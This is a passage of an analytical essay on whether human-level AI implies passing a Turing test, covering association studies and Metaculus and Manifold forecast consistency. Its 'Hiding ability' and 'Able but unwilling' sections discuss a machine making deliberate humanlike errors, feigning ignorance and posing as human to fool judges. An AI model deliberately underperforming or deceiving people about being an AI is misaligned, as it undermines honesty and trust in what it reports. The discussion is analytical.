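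The models did far worse when they had to come up with associations themselves. They listed four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The correlation between the kinds of things they listed and the kinds people listed was about 0.37 at best, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models listed more related words and fewer feelings than people did. Their answers also resembled each other much more than they resembled people's.

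A judge who knew this could ask both candidates for associations with a few dozen abstract words. The list would need to be fairly long because a single human foil would match the average less closely than a group does. Even so, the foil would probably win. A model with a good persona prompt might do better, but these experiments didn't test that.

Language models also still do poorly with invented words. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave five models an Italian word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) and asked which of two made-up words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. The models' choices matched those of individual Italians between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, and only one of the ten results was clearly better than guessing. Telling the models to answer as young native speakers didn't help. The Italians often disagreed, so even a model that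 always chose the majority answer would have matched individuals only about 70% of the time.

A much simpler program, fastText, reached 66%. It learns from text alone, by tracking short runs of letters inside words, so lacking a body can't fully explain the language models' problem. The problem may arise because they process text in chunks that often cut across the letter patterns people respond to. The comparison somewhat favours fastText, because the original experimenters had used it to choose the words. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people could partly guess the meanings of words a model had invented, so models do pick up some associations between sound and meaning.

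In these results, greater ability didn't reliably make models more humanlike. Larger models gave better ratings in Chlapanis and colleagues' experiments, but their free associations weren't reliably closer to people's. In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B matched human judgments about the sounds of words better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did. So French was probably wrong that a machine needs a human life to answer as we do, but right that a very intelligent machine could answer differently.

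### Hiding ability

A machine can also fail the imitation game by answering better than a person would. In Turing's sample conversation, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent takes about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, so the respondent forgot to carry a 1 into the hundreds column, as people often do.

Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise expose it. The mistakes also have to be ones a person might plausibly make. An answer of 12 instead of 105,621 would convince nobody, so the machine needs to know what errors people make as well as how to add.

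Knowledge causes the same problem. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* quotes Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, the chatbot that won the Loebner Prize's bronze medal in 2018, on the example of asking for the population of Norway. He says that an exact figure wouldn't seem very humanlike, whereas "no idea" would, but that the more human answer is neither intelligent nor useful. A developer who wants a useful product will therefore train it to give the figure.

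Hiding knowledge is probably easy for a system that can do everything else the game requires. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* suggests that some extra training, or even a prompt, might be enough, though a system without either would fail. GPT-4.5's wins with a persona prompt support this, but Jones and Bergen's software also helped by adding delays for thinking and typing.

GPT-4.5 won much less often without that prompt, which shows that a model can become less humanlike without becoming less able. Making it better at mathematics wouldn't have helped it win. This doesn't refute the claim that a human-level AI would pass, because GPT-4.5 wasn't human-level. A more capable system might work out what to hide, as GPT-5.2 largely did when it wrote its own instructions for the Finnish test. But ignorance is much easier to fake than an association. A system can claim not to know the population of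 Norway, but if it doesn't know how people feel about a wet bath towel, it has to find out.

### Able but unwilling

If a company trained a human-level AI always to say that it is an AI when asked, the AI would fail every imitation game, even if it could write a convincing human character in a novel. A judge could identify it with one question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds and so gives itself away when the judge asks "Are you a machine?"

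In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French says he would be happy with a machine that told him it was a computer, had no interest in fooling him, and would rather discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis. It couldn't pass an imitation game, partly because it wouldn't know what falling off a bicycle feels like. That gap in its knowledge is a limit on its ability, unlike its lack of interest in passing.

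The claim that human-level AI entails passing is therefore plausible only if it means being able to pass, and it must specify which changes to the system are allowed. A system might pass as its developer released it, only with a different prompt, or only after more training. If any amount of retraining counts, the claim is almost trivial, because developers could train the same network to do nearly anything. But if only the released version counts, a company could make the claim false by making its AI honest about being an AI. A reasonable compromise is to allow new instructions and enough training to undo a refusal to pose as human, but not training that teaches the system how people talk.

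It would be hard to confirm that a system could pass if it won't play. Researchers could ask it to write one side of a conversation as fiction and see whether readers think a real person wrote that side. This would be weaker evidence than a live game, because no judge could follow up on a suspicious answer. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet doesn't allow this substitute, so an honest human-level AI wouldn't win the bet for Kurzweil unless somebody trained it to pretend to be human.

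### Could it build an imitator?

The best argument that human-level AI leads to a pass is that such an AI could work on its own shortcomings. If it can do every cognitive task that people can, it can do AI research. It could collect thousands of human conversations, pay people to answer questions like French's, train a model on the answers, and hire judges to find out how they can still tell the model from a person. None of these steps requires it to seem human. The endless supply of invented words wouldn't be a serious obstacle, because the model could learn the general pattern from a large sample of ratings.

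Turing's paper offers some support in principle for the view that it would. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. If such a machine could reproduce human conversation, some computer program could too, and the AI would only have to find that program. But Turing notes that the computer needs a new program for each machine it mimics, so the argument doesn't imply that a computer running a program that does brilliant research will also talk like a person.

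Commenters on *On the Loebner Silver Prize* discussed whether a system could satisfy the weak AGI question by July 2024. One suggested considering instead how AI might completely automate AI research by then, which the commenter thought mattered more than being able to win the silver medal. The commenter also thought that automating AI research implied the ability to win the medal, though only "after a brief period" of AI rapidly improving AI.

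The post's author agreed that automated research could be a step towards the medal but thought it might well be harder. A machine posing as an ordinary person needn't be a brilliant researcher, since very few people are. The author thought automated research seemed easier only in that the system wouldn't have to pretend to be human or play down its abilities, and considered this difference minor. It may be minor in terms of the work required, but it means that having one ability doesn't guarantee having the other.

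So the argument supports "soon after" but not "at once". Polling people takes time, however clever the researcher is. The argument also shows only that some system able to pass would soon exist, not that the system that did the research could pass. The programmers who built the first chess computer to beat a world champion couldn't have beaten him themselves. Somebody also has to want an imitator, and a company with an automated research staff may prefer to use its computing power to develop better chips or new drugs.

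A forecaster can still put a number on the argument. Let A be the event that AI can fully automate AI research, and let d be the longest time she expects it to take from then until a machine can pass. For any date t:

P(pass by t + d) ≥ P(A by t) − P(the delay exceeds d)

Suppose she gives A a 40% chance by the end of 2029 and thinks there is a 5% chance that the delay will exceed a year. She should then give at least a 35% chance that a machine able to pass will exist by the end of 2030. Her probability that such a machine will exist by the end of 2029 can be much lower without contradiction.

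### Which definitions guarantee a pass?

Under the broadest definition, a human-level AI can do every cognitive task people can do, which seems to guarantee that it could pass. People can convince a stranger in a text chat that they are human, so such an AI must be able to as well. French's questions don't change this, because answering them as a human would is also something people do easily.

People can convince a judge that they are human without pretending to be anything they aren't. They may be bad at passing as a different kind of being, like the man in Turing's example who poses as a machine. The men in the Canterbury experiment often passed as women, but they had far more in common with women than a machine has with men or women. An AI that was only as good at impersonation as people are could therefore fail. The definition of human-level AI guarantees a pass only if "every task"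 includes convincing a judge that the AI is human, by whatever means.

Another common definition of human-level AI is AI that can replace any remote worker, meaning someone who does their whole job through a computer. An AI could do most of these jobs without convincing clients or colleagues that it was human. A few jobs do require that, such as investigating fraud under a false identity, so whether this definition requires passing an imitation game depends on how literally a forecaster takes "any".

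In the table, "able to pass" leaves aside whether the system would agree to play.

| Definition of human-level AI | Does it entail being able to pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can do every cognitive task that people can do | Yes, if convincing a judge that you are human counts as a task | People can do it, so the AI must be able to as well |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No | Very little paid work requires posing as a human, and "most" leaves room for gaps |
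| Can replace any remote worker | Only on a literal reading of "any" | Most of these jobs can be done openly by an AI, but a few require a convincing human identity |
| Can fully automate AI research | No, but a system that can pass could follow soon | Research doesn't require humanlike answers, though it could produce a system that gives them |
| Meets the strong AGI question's conditions | Yes, for that question's two-hour test | Passing is one of the conditions, but this doesn't guarantee passing a harder test, such as Barnett's with expert judges |

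## Do forecast dates respect the logical order of these milestones?

Forecast dates mostly respect the logical order of these milestones. Definitions fix the order of only a few of them, and no published forecast clearly breaks that order, although differences in wording make some pairs of forecasts look contradictory. Many forecasters give passing a Turing test much better odds than AGI by the same year, which suggests they don't believe a pass implies human-level AI.

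In October 2026, the Metaculus community gave weak AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 3 September 2027 and strong AGI a 50% chance by 8 November 2030. These forecasts may be out of date, because Metaculus had shown exactly the same figures in late July. They also included a 25% chance of weak AGI by 23 September 2026, but the question was still open in late October. An up-to-date forecast would be unlikely to put that much probability on dates that had already passed, unless forecasters thought a qualifying system already existed and Metaculus had not yet counted it.

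October 2025 is a better month for comparing all the questions because their figures come from about the same time. Anthony's weak AGI question then had a median of 17 October 2027, and the strong AGI question had a median of June 2033. Metaculus put Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test at 10 May 2029 and gave a computer an 85% chance of passing the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030.

### Which milestones have a fixed order?

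If milestone A entails milestone B, B can't have a later date than A. The table applies this rule to six pairs. The dates are from October 2025 unless marked otherwise.

| A | B | Does A entail B? | Forecast for A | Forecast for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Ability to pass a two-hour adversarial test with any judges | Yes | June 2033 | No separate forecast |
| Strong AGI | Barnett's test | No, because its judges must be experts | June 2033 | May 2029 |
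| Strong AGI | Weak AGI | No, because strong AGI includes no Atari game | June 2033 | October 2027 |
| Weak AGI | "Silver" Turing test | Yes | About 31% by the start of 2026, 50% by the end (January 2025) | 60% by 2026 (December 2024) |
| Weak AGI | The Loebner Prize's own silver medal | No, because a similar test is enough | December 2026 (January 2025) | July 2031 (March 2025) |
| Kurzweil–Kapor pass | Strong AGI | No | 85% before 2030 | About a third before 2030 |

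There seems to be no forecast for a two-hour adversarial test on its own. But under the rule, anyone who accepts the newer strong AGI median should give at least a 50% chance that a machine able to pass such a test will exist by November 2030.

Metaculus forecasters put Barnett's test four years before strong AGI. The reverse order would also have been consistent, since a system might fool ordinary judges for two hours and still fail with experts. The quartiles are in the same order as the forecast dates. Forecasters gave Barnett's test a 25% chance by November 2026 and a 75% chance by October 2033, compared with October 2028 and June 2045 for strong AGI. The quartiles matter because two forecasts can have medians in the right order and still break the rule for other years.

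The silver test and weak AGI are the only pair in the table with a fixed order and a forecast for each. "By 2026" could mean the start or the end of that year, but either way, the 60% that Metaculus gave the silver test is higher than the probability of weak AGI, as the order requires. The 31% and the "third" in the last row are straight-line estimates between the published quartiles. The check is imperfect because the silver question had already closed to new predictions, so its 60% may be older than the weak AGI figures.

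Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had a median more than four years later than that of the weak AGI question. This looks like a violation of the logical order, but the silver medal question required the defunct contest to award an actual medal, and the weak AGI question doesn't.

### Do forecasters think a pass implies human-level AI?

Metaculus' odds on the bet suggest that forecast dates don't respect the logical order, at least if strong AGI is the standard for human-level AI. Someone who gives a computer an 85% chance of winning the bet for Kurzweil before 2030, and strong AGI about a 33% chance of arriving by then, must think there is at least about a 52% chance that a computer will win before strong AGI arrives. According to the bet's preamble, that computer would have shown human-level intelligence.

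However, the strong AGI question includes a model car and two sets of exam-style problems, so a forecaster could give these numbers merely because she expects robots to progress slowly. A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute avoided that problem with a question that didn't mention a car. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes the question as being about a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 2046 among experts.

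After the tournament, the institute surveyed participants about AGI in an economic sense, meaning AI that can cheaply substitute for all human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the experts 25%.

A superforecaster who held both of the group's views would think it at least 37% likely that by 2070 a system will have met all four conditions without AI having replaced human labour or had a comparable effect. The four conditions include passing the Turing test. If passing the test guaranteed that AI would have such an effect, the group's 13% forecast for that effect would have to be at least 50%, because the group thinks a system is at least that likely to meet all four conditions by 2070.

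The people who answered the two questions were not exactly the same. About 33 superforecasters gave dates for the first question, and 78 answered the survey, which offered no reward for accuracy. But the difference in who answered seems unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

### Why are Manifold's dates so different?

In November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two markets on whether a computer would win the bet for Kurzweil, at 52% and 55%. The Metaculus forecast had been 85% a few weeks earlier. The two groups of forecasters disagreed, and wording can't explain much of the gap, because the market at 55% had the same title as the Metaculus question.

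Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test is harder to interpret. Its headline year was 2031 in April 2025, 2032 in December, 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May. Read as forecasts of ability, these dates would suggest that AI progress had slowed severely.

The headline is an average, not a median, and the last available answer, 2049, covers every later year as well. In the spring of 2025 one trader worked out that the years up to 2029 had a combined probability of 62%, although the headline said 2031. A small change in the chance of "2049 or later" moves the average a long way. Suppose the rest of the probability averages out at 2028, and let p be the share on the last answer:

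2028 × (1 − p) + 2049 × p = 2046

This gives p ≈ 86%, compared with 19% when the headline date was 2032. Most of the probability had moved to the answer that effectively means "not in the foreseeable future", so traders hadn't come to expect a pass in 2046 in particular.

The traders' comments suggest why. One trader sold because they expected developers to keep training the leading models not to appear human, which could delay an answer by years even if the ability existed. The market is officially about ability, but traders seem to be betting on whether somebody will build and test a deceptive model. Manifold also uses play money, so a few determined traders may have had a large effect.

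Manifold's copy of the strong AGI question also appears to clash with the high-quality test. Its average was 2036 in April 2026, earlier than the high-quality test's average in both March and May, even though strong AGI includes a two-hour adversarial test. The date rule applies to averages too, because if one milestone can't come after another in any possible future, its average date can't be later. The cut-off at 2049 doesn't explain the clash, since it makes the high-quality test's average earlier than it would otherwise be.

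The wording probably does, because the strong AGI question doesn't require expert judges and can resolve even if nobody holds a test. The copy also had only 23 traders, while the other market had about 1,100.

### Four conditions, one date

A question with several conditions resolves when a system has met all of them. Its date is therefore at least as late as the date for the hardest condition, and usually later, because one of the other conditions may take longer to meet.

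Suppose a forecaster thinks each of the weak AGI question's four conditions has a 50% chance of being within reach by September 2027. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all four would be:

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

The Metaculus question requires four conditions, one of which is passing a Loebner-type test, and its median forecast gives a 50% chance that all four will be met by September 2027. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84%, because 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. They aren't independent, since progress on one often helps with the others, and if they always arrived together, 50% for each would be enough. The median therefore implies at least a 50% chance, and probably a good deal more, that a machine able to pass a Loebner-type test will exist by September 2027.

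The requirement for a single system pushes the date back further, because different systems may be the first to meet different conditions.

This also affects how people should read the headline. In the 2023 discussion of Leong's post, one commenter asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when GPT-4 already seemed more intelligent than the name implied. Another replied that the question was about "these specific resolution criteria", not weak AGI. That is correct, but some forecasters may well be answering according to their own idea of AGI.

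### Is an unrun test keeping the weak AGI question open?

Language models have already passed 15-minute games, so the weak AGI question may remain open only because nobody has run the right test. The history of the forecasts gives this explanation some support, but less than it first appears to.

The table shows how the two medians have moved. The figures for 2020, early 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the February 2021 figure from Astral Codex Ten, and the October 2022 figures from Hadshar. The later figures come from Metaculus, in one case through a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

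| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| January 2025 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
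| October 2026 (unchanged since July) | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median forecast date for weak AGI moved more than 20 years earlier between 2020 and 2023, then began to move later. Over the 17 months from January 2025 to June 2026, it slipped by about 18 months, so weak AGI stayed about two years away. AI improved rapidly over the same period, which suggests that the date slipped because the test had not been run.

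But a forecast that recedes with the calendar doesn't reveal what people are waiting for. If there is always a 29% chance that the question will resolve within a year, the median will always be two years away, because:

(1 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.5

That 29% could be either the chance that somebody organises a suitable test or the chance that a developer builds a system that learns the Atari game quickly enough.

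The strong AGI question helps to separate these possibilities, because a developer's statement can resolve it without a test. Its date slipped by more than three years between February and October 2025, while the weak AGI date slipped by about ten months between January and October. If unrun tests were the main problem, the strong AGI date should have slipped less than the weak AGI date. Forecasters had apparently also become more pessimistic about AI ability or the exact conditions, not only about whether anyone would organise a Turing test.

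Both forecast dates then moved earlier in the summer of 2026, weak AGI by nearly ten months and strong AGI by more than two years. Nobody appears to have announced a new Loebner-type contest in those weeks. If all the forecasters had thought that only the test was missing, news about AI's abilities would have given them little reason to change the date.

Opinions about which of the four conditions is hardest have also changed. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* named the Turing test as the hardest, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. Later, on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader who bet against it cited Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. That fits the view that GPT-4.5 had met every condition except Montezuma's Revenge.

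The missing contest probably explains part of the delay, but a contest alone might not end it, because the Atari condition could also be unmet for lack of a demonstration. A developer has little commercial reason to give its best model 100 hours with a game from 1984 and document the result. When this condition is met may therefore depend more on what companies bother to test than on what their models can do.

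### From the silver test to AGI

Metaculus asks forecasters how many years will pass between the silver test and AGI, which assumes that the silver test will be passed first. In October 2025, the median forecast was 1.33 years, with quartiles of 1.07 and 2.84. Only 41 people had made a forecast.

The assumption that AGI won't come before the test is safe only for some meanings of "AGI". The question opened in May 2020, three months before the strong AGI question. If "AGI" means weak AGI, the order is guaranteed, because weak AGI includes a silver-type test. If it means AI that can do most jobs, the order isn't guaranteed, since such an AI might be unable or unwilling to pose as a person. A forecaster who expects AGI to come first couldn't enter a sensible number of years.

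The median forecast of 1.33 years between the silver test and AGI is also hard to reconcile with the other dates. Some people think GPT-4.5 passed the silver test in March 2025. If it did, the median implies AGI by about July 2026, and the upper quartile implies it by about January 2028. Metaculus' median date for strong AGI is November 2030. Anyone who accepts that date has to conclude either that no AI has passed the silver test yet or that the wait will be much longer than 1.33 years.

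The forecasts are in tension even if GPT-4.5 didn't pass. The latest median for weak AGI was September 2027, and a silver-type pass can come no later than weak AGI. The strong AGI median is about three years and two months after that date. The difference between two medians isn't the same as the median wait, but this gap is well over twice the forecast wait of 1.33 years and lies outside that forecast's quartiles. The most likely explanation is that the 41 forecasters had an easier kind of AGI in mind or haven't updated their answers for a long time.

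### Forecasts without an imitation game

When forecasters define AGI by a Turing test, the test and AGI necessarily have the same date. In January 2023, according to Hadshar, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. These are forecasts of a machine passing Samotsvety's adversarial Turing test. Samotsvety acknowledged that a pass could come well after very capable AI, so the chance of very capable AI by 2030 should have been higher than 31%, though we can't tell from the published number how much higher.

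The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, does not use an imitation game. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) bases its forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. Its main milestones concern research and work. A "superhuman AI researcher" arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

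In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From those figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

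Metaculus forecasters gave strong AGI only a 25% chance by late March 2028. Both forecasts could be right under the definitions used, because an AI could outperform experts at white-collar work without being able to assemble a model car, and its developers may not have trained it to pass as human. But the simpler explanation is that the forecasts come from different people with different views, and that Metaculus' figures may predate the METR report.

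Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group goes too far and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns that people discussing timelines often mean the time until different things. This is especially relevant here because none of the AI Futures milestones is a Turing test.

A reader can still use the rule for delayed milestones to derive a lower bound on the chance that a machine able to pass a Turing test will exist by a given date. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027, and a 10% chance that building a machine able to pass the test would take more than another year. She should then give at least a 40% chance that such a machine will exist by the end of 2028.

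### How far should a pass move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster accepts the Metaculus median and gives strong AGI a 50% chance by November 2030. In 2028 a university runs Barnett's test on the best system available. She thinks the system will pass with probability 60% if strong AGI is going to arrive by November 2030, and with probability 20% if it isn't. After a pass, her forecast should rise to:

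(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

That is a big change, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that strong AGI won't arrive by then. If the system fails, the forecast should fall to 0.20 / 0.60, or about 33%.

In this example, a pass is three times as likely if strong AGI is near as if it isn't. For a five-minute test with lay judges, the forecaster might expect a 2028 system to pass with probability 95% if strong AGI is near and 90% if it isn't. A pass would then raise her forecast that strong AGI is near only from 50% to 51%.

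If nobody may run the test at all, silence means little. Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will run Barnett's test in 2028, and that this has nothing to do with how close strong AGI is. The chance of an announced pass is then 15% if strong AGI will arrive by November 2030 and 5% if it won't. An announced pass is still three times as likely in the first case, so it should still raise her forecast to 75%. But if the year ends and all she knows is that nobody has announced a pass, her forecast should be:

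(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 47%

A year without an announced pass lowers her forecast by about three percentage points, while a failed test would lower it by about 17.
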